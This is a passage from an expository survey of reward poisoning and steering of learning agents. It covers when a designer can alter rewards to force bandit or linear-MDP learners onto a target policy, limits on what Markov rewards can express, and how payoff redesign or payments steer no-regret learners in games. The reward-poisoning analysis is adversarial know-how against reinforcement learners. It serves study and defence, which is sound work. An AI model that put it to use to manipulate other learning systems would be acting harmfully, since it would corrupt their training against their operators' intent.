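So far the designer can change the reward for one action without affecting what the agent believes about the others, as is true when the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for each action. Enforcement can then fail only because the changes are limited. For example, if the designer can change each reward by at most 0.25, the target's reward can rise to 0.65 and the alternative's can fall to 0.75, so the target's is still lower.

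Many learners have too many actions to store a separate reward estimate for each, so they describe each action by a list of features and estimate a weight for each feature. To predict an action's reward, they multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. Experience with one action therefore changes the predictions for others, which can make it impossible to get the learner to adopt the target policy by changing its rewards.

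Suppose a program recommends films and describes each by its shares of comedy and drama. A pure comedy has features (1, 0), a pure drama (0, 1), and a film that is half of each (0.5, 0.5). If the program predicts reward as a weighted sum of these features, its prediction for the mixed film is always the average of its predictions for the other two. The mixed film can tie with the others but never beat both, so the designer cannot make it the program's only top choice, however much they change the rewards.

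Adding a feature removes the obstacle. If the mixed film also has a third feature equal to 1, which the other two films lack, the designer can set the weights to 0, 0 and 0.4. The mixed film then gets a reward of 0.4 and the others get 0.

In other cases the designer can make the target best, but only by changing the rewards by an amount that never falls. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three actions and one state. The true weights are (1, 1). The table shows the rewards under these weights and three other sets.

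| Action | Features | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (−2, 1) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The cost per round can vanish only if the target's reward stays at 1, because the learner will eventually take that action almost every time. This fixes the second weight at 1. The rewards of the other two actions then add up to 4 whatever the first weight is, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which exceeds the target's reward. Weights of (0, −1) give the target the highest reward, but the designer then has to lower that reward by 2 in nearly every round. If the third action didn't exist, weights of (−2, 1) would give the target the highest reward at no lasting cost.

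### A test for tasks with several steps

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to linear MDPs, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features for each state-action pair. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps.

They give a convex quadratic program, another type of optimisation that standard software can solve, to decide whether a target policy is within reach. The program chooses new reward weights for each step to make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

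- in every state the target policy can visit, the target action's Q-value exceeds that of every other action by at least ε;
- in those states, the reward for the target action stays as it was;
- the weights stay within a fixed size limit.

If the largest possible margin is positive, a designer can get any no-regret learner to follow the target in almost every episode, at an average cost per episode that falls to zero. If that margin is zero or negative, no designer can guarantee this.

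The positive case works like the two-action example. The designer calculates rewards with the new weights only when the learner departs from the target, and a no-regret learner departs from it less and less often.

The negative case requires only one ordinary no-regret learner that the designer can't steer with small changes to the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, a standard method that estimates linear Q-values and adds a bonus for actions it is unsure about. Suppose it followed the target in almost every episode while the average change to the rewards shrank to zero. Nearly all its data on the target's actions would then be genuine, so its estimates for them would become accurate. To keep choosing those actions, it would also have to rate the alternatives no higher. Its estimates would therefore form a solution of the program with a margin of at least zero, which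 is impossible if the maximum is negative.

The film example is exactly on the boundary because its largest margin is zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the target to be strictly best, so they count such targets as out of reach. But they don't claim that a target is out of reach for every learner when the program finds no positive margin. A learner that kept a separate record for each film would come to prefer the mixed one if the designer lowered the rewards for the other two.

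### Does the test predict what happens?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the prediction on three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged robot run (Half-Cheetah), getting a car up a hill (MountainCar), and balancing a pendulum upright (Pendulum). None of these is a linear MDP, so they trained neural networks to find features that made each task approximately linear. The training involves chance, so repeated runs on the same task produced different features, only some of which passed the test.

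They collected 100 environments for each prediction and trained the learner for up to 20,000 episodes in each. They then checked whether the total cost levelled off and whether the learner adopted the target policy. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the prediction was right by each measure.

| Task | Target policy | Predicted success: cost / behaviour | Predicted failure: cost / behaviour |
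|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum sideways | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The test was very reliable when it predicted success. When it predicted failure, between 5% and 12% of attempts succeeded anyway. Some errors are expected because the features were only approximately linear and 20,000 episodes may be too few to distinguish a cost that levels off from one that grows slowly. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that every other method would fail.

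The same task could pass with one set of features and fail with another, so the result reflects how a learner represents the task more than the task itself. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear environment. One failed test wouldn't show that a robot can't be taught to run backwards.

### Goals that no reward can express

A designer with an unlimited budget and a separate reward for every state and action still can't express every goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who has a set of acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. The paper proves that for some sets, no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state) can do this.

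The two smallest examples each have two states and two actions. In the first, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can favour one over the other. This is harmless because the agent behaves the same way under both. In the second, the designer accepts any policy that chooses different actions in the two states.

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and switches on a red or a blue light in each. The designer wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't mind which room gets which. Let a and b be the total discounted rewards in room 1 from always choosing red and always choosing blue, respectively, and let c and d be the same totals for room 2.

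| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both beat the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, all four policies are. The designer can easily enforce red in room 1 and blue in room 2, but has to give up the other acceptable policy.

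The same reasoning applies to a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never turns. If the four policies of always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down are all optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so turning any number of times is also optimal.

Rewards can express more sets of acceptable policies if those policies don't all have to be equally good. Suppose the designer accepts every policy except choosing blue in both rooms. Any reward that makes the other three policies optimal also makes the rejected one optimal. But a penalty for each blue light ranks all three above the rejected one, with red in both rooms first and the two mixed policies next.

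Abel and colleagues also give a linear program that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. As in policy teaching, it only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that even if a goal has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

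Giving the robot a memory solves the problem with the lights. If the state includes the colour of the last light, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot chooses the other colour. The robot then alternates between red and blue, so one room always gets red and the other always gets blue.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain what goes wrong without the memory. They give five conditions on a designer's preferences between possible histories. A Markov reward can represent those preferences, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, if and only if all five hold. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the preference between them but never reverse it. The lights example violates this condition because, in room 2, red is the better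 choice after blue in room 1 but the worse choice after red.

Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (those that never randomise), there is a multidimensional reward that picks out that set. For the lights, one score could count red lights and another blue ones, and a policy would be acceptable if it earned at least one of each per round trip. But an ordinary learner maximises a single total, so the designer would also need a learner that can meet several requirements at once.

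## Steering several learners in repeated play

A designer with one learner can leave the target policy's rewards alone and make the alternatives worse, so the learner receives altered rewards only when it tries an alternative. The same idea works when several learners play a game, although each one's rewards then depend on what the others are learning. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows how to do this when the designer may both raise and lower payoffs.

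In this model, no-regret learners repeat a one-shot game for T rounds. They don't know the payoffs in advance, and each sees only its own payoff after a round. The designer knows the original game and can change the payoff table before every round. The target is one action for each player, and it doesn't have to be an equilibrium. The designer's cost in a round is the total size of the changes to the payoffs the players actually receive, so taxes and subsidies both count. The designer wants the players to choose the target in almost every round and the average cost per round to fall to zero.

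### Making every target action dominant

The designer leaves the payoffs at the target as they were and rewrites the other outcomes. Let uᵢ* be player i's original payoff at the target, M the number of players, and d the number of players who choose their target actions in a given outcome. Player i's new payoff in that outcome is

- uᵢ* + (1 − d/M)ρ if player i chooses its target action,
- uᵢ* − (d/M)ρ if it does not.

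The designer chooses the margin parameter ρ. If every player chooses its target action, d = M and the payoff is uᵢ*, as before. A player that switches to its target action raises d by one and its own payoff by exactly (1 − 1/M)ρ, whatever the others do, so every target action is strictly dominant.

In the prisoner's dilemma with mutual cooperation as the target and ρ = 2, the new payoffs are as follows.

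| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Defecting now costs a player 1 in either case.

Ma and colleagues also require the new payoffs to stay within the range of the original ones, which is 0 to 5 here, so the designer has to raise some payoffs as well as lower others. A lone cooperator originally earns 0, the minimum allowed, so cooperating against a defector can become strictly better than defecting only if the designer raises that payoff. Without the limit, a fine for defecting would be enough. Their formula works only if each target payoff is at least ρ from both ends of the range, so ρ can be at most 2 in this game.

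The formula uses the original payoffs only at the target, so it can change other payoffs unnecessarily. For example, it raises the payoff for mutual defection from 1 each to 3 each. Ma and colleagues suggest keeping an original payoff wherever it already favours the target more strongly than the formula's payoff does. A player facing a defector then gets 4 by cooperating and the original 1 by defecting. This version changes the payoffs less and gives players a stronger incentive to play the target actions. However, unlike the plain formula, it may not keep a zero-sum game zero-sum.

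### Counting the mistakes

The proof that learners settle on the target takes only a few lines. In every round where player i departs from its target action, it earns (1 − 1/M)ρ less than that action would have earned. The target action is therefore the best single action in hindsight, and

regret of player i = (1 − 1/M)ρ × (number of rounds in which player i departs from it).

A learner with little regret must have made few departures. Adding them up over the players gives

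rounds off target ≤ (sum of the players' regrets) / [(1 − 1/M)ρ].

The designer incurs no cost in rounds when the players are at the target, and at most a fixed cost in any other round. The number of rounds off target and the total cost therefore grow no faster than the players' regret.

Suppose each player in the dilemma has a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds. The margin is 1, so each has defected 1,000 times, and at most 2,000 rounds included a defection. A round with one defector costs 7, because the designer raises the cooperator's payoff from 0 to 4 and lowers the defector's from 5 to 2. The total cost is at most 14,000, or 0.014 per round. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, this limit falls to 0.0014 per round after 100 million rounds. A designer who could only offer bonuses would pay 4 in every round of mutual cooperation.

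Ma and colleagues point out in the version they published in 2022 that the redesign costs the designer nothing when the players play the target, like a promise in k-implementation that never has to be paid. But their players, unlike those in k-implementation, have to find the target by trial and error, so the designer bears most of the cost in the early rounds.

### Targets at the edge of the allowed range

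The construction fails if a player's payoff at the target is already the lowest allowed. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs from −1 to 1, suppose the designer wants Row to choose rock and Column to choose paper. Row then earns −1, so the designer can't make any alternative strictly worse, and a no-regret learner has no reason to stay with an action that only ties with the others.

Ma and colleagues get round this by offering better payoffs at the target and gradually withdrawing them. They mix two games. In the first, the target pays each player 0 and its actions are strictly dominant. The second pays −1 to Row and 1 to Column whatever they do. If the players' regret grows as √T, the weight on the first game in round t is

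wₜ = t^(ε − 1/2),

where the designer picks ε between 0 and 1/2. The table shows Row's payoffs against paper when ε = 0.3.

| Round | Rock (the target) | Paper or scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.75 | −0.87 |
| 10,000,000 | −0.96 | −0.98 |

Rock stays strictly better, but the margin shrinks over time. The designer has to shrink it slowly enough that players who ignored it would still incur too much regret. The margin is smallest in the last round, when it is proportional to T^(ε − 1/2). Dividing a regret of order √T by this smallest margin shows that the players can depart from the target in at most about T^(1 − ε) rounds.

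The designer now also pays when the players choose the target, by an amount proportional to wₜ. These payments total about T^(1/2 + ε) over T rounds. A larger ε means fewer departures but a higher cost at the target. The two balance at ε = 1/4, where both totals grow as T^(3/4) and the average cost falls as T^(−1/4). To halve the average cost, the designer needs 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when the target is away from the edge.

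### How fast the learners settle in simulations

Ma and colleagues tested the designs on learners that use EXP3.P, a standard algorithm whose regret grows as √T and which needs to see only its own payoffs. The games were:

- a volunteer's dilemma with three players, in which a player who leaves the work to others gains 1, but everyone loses 10 if nobody volunteers. The target is for all three to volunteer;
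- a shared pasture, where two farmers can each graze up to 15 sheep and the price per sheep falls as the total rises. In equilibrium each grazes 12 and earns about 29.4. The target is 10 each, which earns them about 31.6;
- a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs from those above and a margin of 0.5;
- rock-paper-scissors with the target of rock against paper and ε = 0.3.

The figures are averages over five runs. Costs are in each game's own units, so they are comparable only along a row.

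| Game | Rounds at the target, for T = 10⁴ / 10⁵ / 10⁶ / 10⁷ | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60% / 82% / 94% / 98% | 0.98 / 0.44 / 0.15 / 0.05 |
| Shared pasture | 41% / 77% / 92% / 98% | 9.4 / 4.2 / 1.4 / 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% / 94% / 98% / 99% | 0.71 / 0.28 / 0.09 / 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 34% / 60% / 76% / 88% | 1.7 / 1.2 / 0.73 / 0.40 |

All four designs work in the long run, but 10,000 rounds can be too few. The farmers, who each have 16 actions to try, hit the target in less than half of those rounds. The rock-paper-scissors players are slower still, as the theory predicts for a target at the edge. In that game, the cheapest ε in runs of up to ten million rounds was between 0.3 and 0.4 rather than 0.25. Longer runs brought it closer to 0.25, so Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulations' limited length.

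A payoff of −0.87 makes little sense in a game where one can only win, lose or draw. The designer can instead give the player either the highest or the lowest value at random, with the odds set to keep the average payoff the same. Rock-paper-scissors players then see only wins and losses, though both may win the same round. This hardly changed the results, with 88% of rounds at the target and an average cost of 0.41 after ten million rounds.

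### Steering with payments alone

Many designers can pay people but can't tax them. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study a designer who can only add to payoffs. In the steering problem, as they call it, the designer must bring no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment falls to zero. The designer knows the game and an upper limit on the players' regret, but not which learning algorithms they use.

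The simplest case is a one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1, repeated for T rounds, where the target is an equilibrium without randomisation. In each round, the designer pays a player

- nothing if it doesn't choose its target action,
- a small bonus α if everyone chooses the target,
- 1 + α if it chooses its target action and somebody else does not.

If qⱼ is the probability that player j chooses its target action, the expected payment to player i is

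pᵢ = qᵢ × (1 + α − product of qⱼ over all the other players).

This is the promise that k-implementation uses to implement an equilibrium at no cost, plus the bonus α. The promised payment of 1 covers the most a player could lose by staying with its target action when another player deviates, and the bonus makes that action better than any other by at least α.

The same counting argument as before limits the mistakes. If a player's average regret per round is r, it departs from its target action in at most a share r/α of rounds. A larger bonus therefore reduces mistakes, but the designer pays it in almost every round. With n players, the average payment to each is at most about

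α + n × r/α.

This is smallest when α is about √(n × r). For learners whose regret grows as √T, r falls as T^(−1/2), so both the average payment and the share of mistakes fall as T^(−1/4).

For example, suppose two players each have a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, so their average regret per round is r = 0.001, and the designer sets the bonus at α = 0.05. Each player departs from the target in at most 2% of rounds. The average payment to each is at most 0.07, made up of 0.05 for the bonus and 0.02 for the rounds in which the other player departs. After 16 million rounds, each player's regret is 4,000 and r = 0.00025. The designer can then halve the bonus to 0.025, which also halves the limits, to 1% of rounds and an average payment of 0.035.

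The bonus breaks ties, so the designer can drop it if every player would lose at least a known amount m by being the only one to depart from the target. The designer then pays a player 1 + m only when another player departs, and the average payment falls as fast as regret does. With m = 1 and r = 0.001, each player departs in at most 0.1% of rounds and receives at most 0.002 per round on average.

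### Why a fixed budget is not enough

The total payment in these schemes grows without limit, though more slowly than the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer with any fixed total budget can fail to steer the learners if the game lasts long enough.

Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose B, 0.5 each if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. Both start by choosing A, and the designer wants both to choose B. A player that switches to B alone loses 0.5, so the designer has to offer more than 0.5 for switching.

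Players might spend the early rounds in some equilibrium of whatever game the payments create. After that, they stay at A whenever the payments leave it an equilibrium. Otherwise, they choose an outcome that pays them more than 0.5 in total and return to A as soon as they can. A budget of 100 runs out after at most 200 such rounds. If the early phase lasts 10,000 rounds, the players spend at most 10,200 rounds away from A, however long the game continues. Measured against the largest possible payoff, their regret never exceeds 2√T, so they still count as no-regret learners.

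### When the designer sees only what happened

In many games, the players move in turn and may not see everything that has happened. A strategy then specifies an action for every situation a player might face, including those that never come up. The designer may see the players' full strategies or only the path that play takes, whereas in a one-shot game there is no difference between the two.

A designer who sees full strategies can do as well as in a one-shot game. Zhang and colleagues pay each player the sum of three terms:

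- a small bonus for following the target;
- what the player's strategy would earn if everyone else followed the target, minus what it actually earns;
- an amount that the player's own choice can't affect, which keeps the payment from being negative.

The second term protects each player from the others' mistakes, so each player learns as if everyone else were already at the target, in which case following the target is a best response. The payment never exceeds 3 in any round, and the average payment and the distance from the target still fall as T^(−1/4).

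If the designer sees only the path of play, no fixed limit on the payment per round is high enough to steer the players in every game. The counterexample is a version of the stag hunt with n players, who each choose Stag or Hare without knowing which of two situations they are in. With probability n/(n + 1), one player decides alone, earning 0.5 for Hare and nothing for Stag, and the others earn nothing. With probability 1/(n + 1), all n players choose in turn, starting with a random one. If all choose Stag, each earns 1, but if anyone chooses Hare, the round ends immediately and everyone earns nothing. Everyone choosing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing Hare, which earns the players half as much.

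Suppose everyone currently chooses Hare. To get one player to try Stag, the designer has to make up the 0.5 that the player loses each time it chooses Stag when deciding alone. The designer could pay for Stag on those occasions, but the payments would never end, because the occasions arise just as often after everyone has switched. Otherwise, the designer can see this player choose Stag only in group rounds that the player happens to start. These are n times rarer than its solo decisions, so the payment would have to exceed n/2, which is 20 with 40 players.

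If the limit is 10, Zhang and colleagues' proof shows that the average payments and the shortfall in the players' earnings add up to at least 1/164, or about 0.006 per round, so they can't both fall to zero even if the players have no regret. A designer who saw the players' full strategies could avoid this problem by paying the lone player for choosing Stag only while the others still intended to choose Hare.

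### Letting the largest payment grow

The designer can still succeed while observing only the path of play if the largest payment may grow with T. The designer pays each player α if everyone has followed the target, but if somebody has departed from it, pays a large amount P to every player who has not. As T grows, α shrinks as T^(−1/8) and P grows as T^(1/8).

The proof relies on the size of P rather than on dominance, because a player may have good reason to follow the target only once the others do. If one player often departs from the target, every other player can earn a great deal by staying on it, so the others almost always do. The player that departs therefore faces nearly the same situation as at the target, where it has nothing to gain by departing.

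Over T rounds, the average payment falls as T^(−1/8) and the distance from the target falls as T^(−1/4). Halving the upper bound on the average payment therefore takes 256 times as many rounds. An informal statement near the start of the paper mislabels this result as one for designers who see full strategies, and gives the slower rate for both quantities.

The formal guarantee is of little use for games of realistic length. For a game with 16 possible endings and a regret of √T, the bound on the average payment falls to 0.1 only after about 10²⁰ rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to reduce the constants in their formulas, and they did not use the theorem's values of α and P in their experiments.

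Instead, they fixed P and adjusted α according to how far the players were from the target. They tested this on three-player Kuhn poker (a card game with a tiny deck), a small version of Battleship, a smuggling game with bribes, and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. All the players used CFR+, a common learning method for such games. The designer computed a target equilibrium beforehand, usually one with the highest total payoff, and made no payments in the first ten rounds.

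The players moved towards the target in every game. In most cases, a P of 8 or less brought them exactly to the equilibrium after finitely many rounds. Larger values worked faster but led to higher payments. These results are consistent with the impossibility result, which shows only that for each limit there is some game in which that limit is too low. However, the experiments used a single learning method, while the theorem covers every no-regret learner.

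### Reaching equilibria that involve chance

Some targets require the players to randomise. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they choose differently, while a third person loses 10 whenever the two players' actions match. The designer may prefer the equilibrium in which both players toss a coin, since their actions then match only half the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that payments alone can't steer all no-regret learners to the target if the average payment must shrink to zero. Their counterexample has two players who, in each round, play an equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. They randomise only if the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomisation. Without substantial payments, they choose matching actions every time. To make a mismatch a pure equilibrium, the designer has to pay each player at least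 2. To make the players randomise, it has to eliminate every pure equilibrium, which also requires large payments at outcomes the players then reach.

The designer can solve this problem with private advice, tossing a coin for each player and telling only that player which action to choose. Following the advice is a strategy with no randomisation, and it is an equilibrium because a player who doesn't know the other's advice gains nothing by ignoring its own. The designer can then steer the players to this equilibrium with the same payments as before, and they converge at the same rates.

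Advice also makes new outcomes possible. In the game with the fast and slow providers, the designer could toss a coin to decide which agent to advise to use the fast one. The agents would never collide and would each earn 5 on average, compared with 3.6 if they randomised separately. In general, advice lets the designer reach any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, meaning any pattern of recommendations that every player is willing to follow if the others do.

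A designer who can lower payoffs can reach some mixed targets without advice, using Wu and colleagues' method for two-player zero-sum games. No-regret learners approach equilibrium on average in these games, so the overall frequency of each action approaches the target even if players keep changing strategies from round to round. The cost doesn't always vanish, because players who randomise may keep reaching the altered payoffs, as they do in the fire and water game.

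The designer may also know its goal but not which equilibrium achieves it. Zhang and colleagues gave a method for finding the best equilibrium while steering the players towards it. If the designer sees full strategies, payments and distances fall as T^(−1/6). They left open whether this is possible in games with several stages when the designer sees only the path of play. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, showed that it is, even if the designer does not initially know the players' payoffs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the distance from following the advice falls as T^(−1/4) and the average payment as T^(−1/8).

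Their result covers a narrower class of equilibria, in which the players receive advice one decision at a time. It also assumes more about the learners. The designer labels each round, and every player must keep a separate learning record for each label and have low regret within each one. A learner that pooled its experience across labels might have low regret overall but high regret within some labels.

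### Why payments alone reach only equilibria

Ma and colleagues can enforce mutual cooperation in the dilemma at a vanishing average cost, but no scheme that only adds payments can. To see why, suppose both players cooperate in 98% of rounds. In each of those rounds, a player would have earned 2 more by defecting, and in the other rounds defecting would have earned it at least as much as what it did. The designer can't reduce these gains, because any payment it attaches to defecting is at least 0. A player with an average regret of 0.001 must therefore have received at least

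0.98 × 2 − 0.001 = 1.959

per round on average, so the designer pays about 3.92 in total.

This argument holds however the designer varies the payments from round to round. As the players approach any target, the average payment to each must approach at least what that player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. These minimum payments add up to the one-shot price of the outcome, which is 4 for mutual cooperation and zero only for an equilibrium. The designer must therefore pay at least as much to steer learners to a non-equilibrium target as to steer perfectly rational players there.

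Controlling what the players know doesn't remove the need for continuing payments either. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two players who decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The designer knows the conditions and can send public signals about them. Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely, not investing earns 0, and when both players invest, each gains 2 in good conditions and loses 4 in bad ones. If both always invest, each loses 1 per round on average whatever the designer signals, so the designer has to pay each of them at least 1 per round on average to keep them investing. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, signals combined with payments can't keep players at the designer's chosen outcome if the average payment per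 round shrinks to zero.

The designer in Ma and colleagues' work avoids these payments by lowering a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2. Like a fine, this costs nothing while both players cooperate.

The same difference explains the rates. A designer who can make the alternatives worse can keep a fixed margin at no cost in the rounds where everyone chooses the target, while one who can only add payments may have to pay for the margin in those rounds, and so has to let it shrink. Ma and colleagues' designer also has to let the margin shrink when the target pays a player the lowest amount allowed, which is why T^(−1/4) appears in both papers.

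| | Game redesign (Ma and colleagues) | Steering (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Raise or lower payoffs within a range | Add payments only |
| Possible targets | Any outcome in which each player takes a definite action | Equilibria without randomisation, and others with advice |
| Average cost in a repeated one-shot game | Falls as T^(−1/2), or as T^(−1/4) at the edge of the range | Falls as T^(−1/4) |

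Zhang and colleagues measure cost as the money the designer hands over, while Ma and colleagues add any money it takes away. When one player defects in the redesigned dilemma, Ma and colleagues' measure gives a cost of 7, because the designer pays the cooperator 4 and takes 3 from the defector. A government that kept the 3 would have a net cost of only 1.

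## When the designer does not know the payoffs, the actions or the motives

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the designer knows the players' payoffs, can see what they do, and can add payments to their existing motives without changing those motives. But a firm that hires a travelling salesperson may not know how much they dislike being away from home, may be unable to see how hard they work on the road, and may offend them by offering a bonus.

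### Learning payoffs by paying

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, worth 0.8 to it, and action B, worth 0.4, and the designer knows neither number. Raising the payment for B until the agent switches can fail to reveal the difference if the agent is a no-regret learner, because such a learner may respond to its whole history and not only to the current payment. If it has so far done much better than any fixed action would have, it can choose badly for a long time and still have low regret.

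Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, found a method that works for every no-regret learner. The designer starts by paying 1 for either action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the other payment by the same amount. On average, the payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, which make both actions worth 1.6. The difference of 0.4 between the payments is how much the agent prefers A.

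The payments lie between 0 and 2 and always average 1 across actions. The proof first shifts the agent's utilities so that they average 0 across actions, which doesn't affect its choices. If an action's shifted utility is u, paying 1 − u would make every action worth exactly 1. The designer's rule for adjusting payments is a no-regret method for keeping the agent's total reward low, so the agent earns at most slightly more than 1 per round on average. If the average payments over all rounds differ from 1 − u, the errors sum to zero across actions, so the payment for some action must be too high on average. The agent would have earned more than 1 per round by always choosing that action. A large error would therefore mean a large regret, which a no-regret learner does not have.

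If the agent's regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the designer can learn the utilities to within ε in a number of rounds proportional to

(m³ + C²m²) / ε².

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. A player's choices reveal only the differences in payoff between its actions, but because the payments are in known units, the designer learns the size of those differences.

When there are several players, the designer studies one player's payoffs at a time. It privately tells each of the others which action to take and pays them 2 for doing so. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so following the instruction is better than any alternative by at least 1. A separate signal marks the rounds in which the designer studies the remaining player's payoffs. A game with two players and two actions each needs four such phases, one for each combination of a player and an opponent's action.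 The method requires every player to have low regret for each signal separately, as in the work of Yorulmaz and Başar.

The number of rounds grows polynomially with M, the number of joint outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten players with two actions each and more than a million for 20 players. Zhang and colleagues also prove two lower bounds on the number of rounds that apply to any method. First, each round may reveal only which of the M outcomes occurred, so learning all n players' payoffs to within an error of ε takes at least about nM × log(1/ε) rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. Second, a player who is allowed some regret can behave as if its payoffs were slightly different, so any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, which is 2,500 when C = 1 and ε = 0.01.

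Once the designer has its estimates, it can steer the players as before. It adds a bonus of slightly more than twice the estimation error, so that a mistaken estimate doesn't make deviating worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues also let the designer keep paying indefinitely if the result is worth the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer would keep paying 4 if it gained 10 per round from mutual cooperation, but not if it gained only 3. The designer's average gain, after payments, falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4). Even a designer who knew every payoff from the start could do no better in the long run against some no-regret learners.

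### Steering a very large population

A designer with too many agents to study individually, such as a city with a million drivers, can treat them as interchangeable. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) does this with a mean-field game (MFG), in which each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on how the whole population is distributed over states and actions. In the paper's version, the population's distribution affects rewards but not the probabilities of moving between states. The designer knows neither the rewards nor those probabilities. After each round, it sees the population's distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent.

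The payments favour actions that too few agents take. Suppose the target is for half the drivers at a junction to turn left, but 70% do. Left then has a shortfall of −0.2 and right a shortfall of 0.2. The payment for each direction is its shortfall, minus the average shortfall under the target policy (here 0), plus just enough to keep any payment from being negative (here 0.2). Turning left therefore earns nothing and turning right earns 0.4. At a split of 60% and 40%, turning right earns 0.2, and at the target nobody receives anything. The designer only compares choices within each state to calculate these payments, so it doesn't need to know where each choice leads.

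The designer does need to know the transition probabilities to pick a good target policy. Widmer and colleagues have the designer keep a set of transition probabilities that fit the data, find the most promising combination of policy and probabilities, and steer the population to that policy. Either the policy turns out to be as good as hoped, or the new data rule out some of the probabilities in the set. The designer changes its target only when the number of observations of some action in some state and period has doubled. This keeps changes rare, because the agents have to adapt to each one. The agents must also have low regret over every stretch of rounds, since low regret overall would allow them to ignore a recent change.

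If the agents have no rewards of their own and learn by a standard gradient method, the total shortfall in the designer's objective and the total payment over T rounds both grow roughly as T^(3/4), so the averages per round fall roughly as T^(−1/4).

The result is weaker if the agents already have rewards of their own. The designer then estimates these rewards and pays agents enough to cancel the differences between them. Suppose one option is worth 0.9 to the agents, another is worth 0.3, and the highest possible reward is 1. The baseline payments are then 0.1 and 0.7, which bring both options up to 1. Widmer and colleagues prove only that the average payment approaches this baseline, and they acknowledge that smaller payments may be enough. If the target is the first option, the designer keeps paying 0.1 even though the agents would prefer that option anyway. If the target is the second,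 the designer pays 0.7 when slightly more than 0.6 would be enough.

### When the learning rule is unknown

A designer may know the game but not how quickly the players adjust. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies learners whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. One motivation for this model is that some people react mostly to recent experience. The designer has a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct, and a fixed number of steps. It can run simulations beforehand, but it can't restart the real players after a failed attempt.

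One test is a stag hunt. Two players earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Hunting is better only if the other player hunts with probability above 2/3, so players who start out cautious drift towards gathering. The designer has 500 steps to get both players to hunt and knows that their average learning rate is either 0.7 or 1.0.

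Huang and colleagues compared strategies designed for each rate with one that updates beliefs about the rate from the players' behaviour. The table shows how often each strategy brought the players within a small tolerance of the best total payoff, and how much it paid.

| Steering strategy | True rate 0.7: success / payment | True rate 1.0: success / payment |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99% / 10.6 | 100% / 8.2 |
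| Designed for 1.0 | 13% / 7.6 | 100% / 5.6 |
| Updates its beliefs | 87% / 10.5 | 99% / 6.1 |

A designer who overestimates the learning rate pays too little and usually fails, while one who underestimates it succeeds but pays about 50% more than necessary. A designer who updates their beliefs about the rate avoids most of the failures and most of the overpayment.

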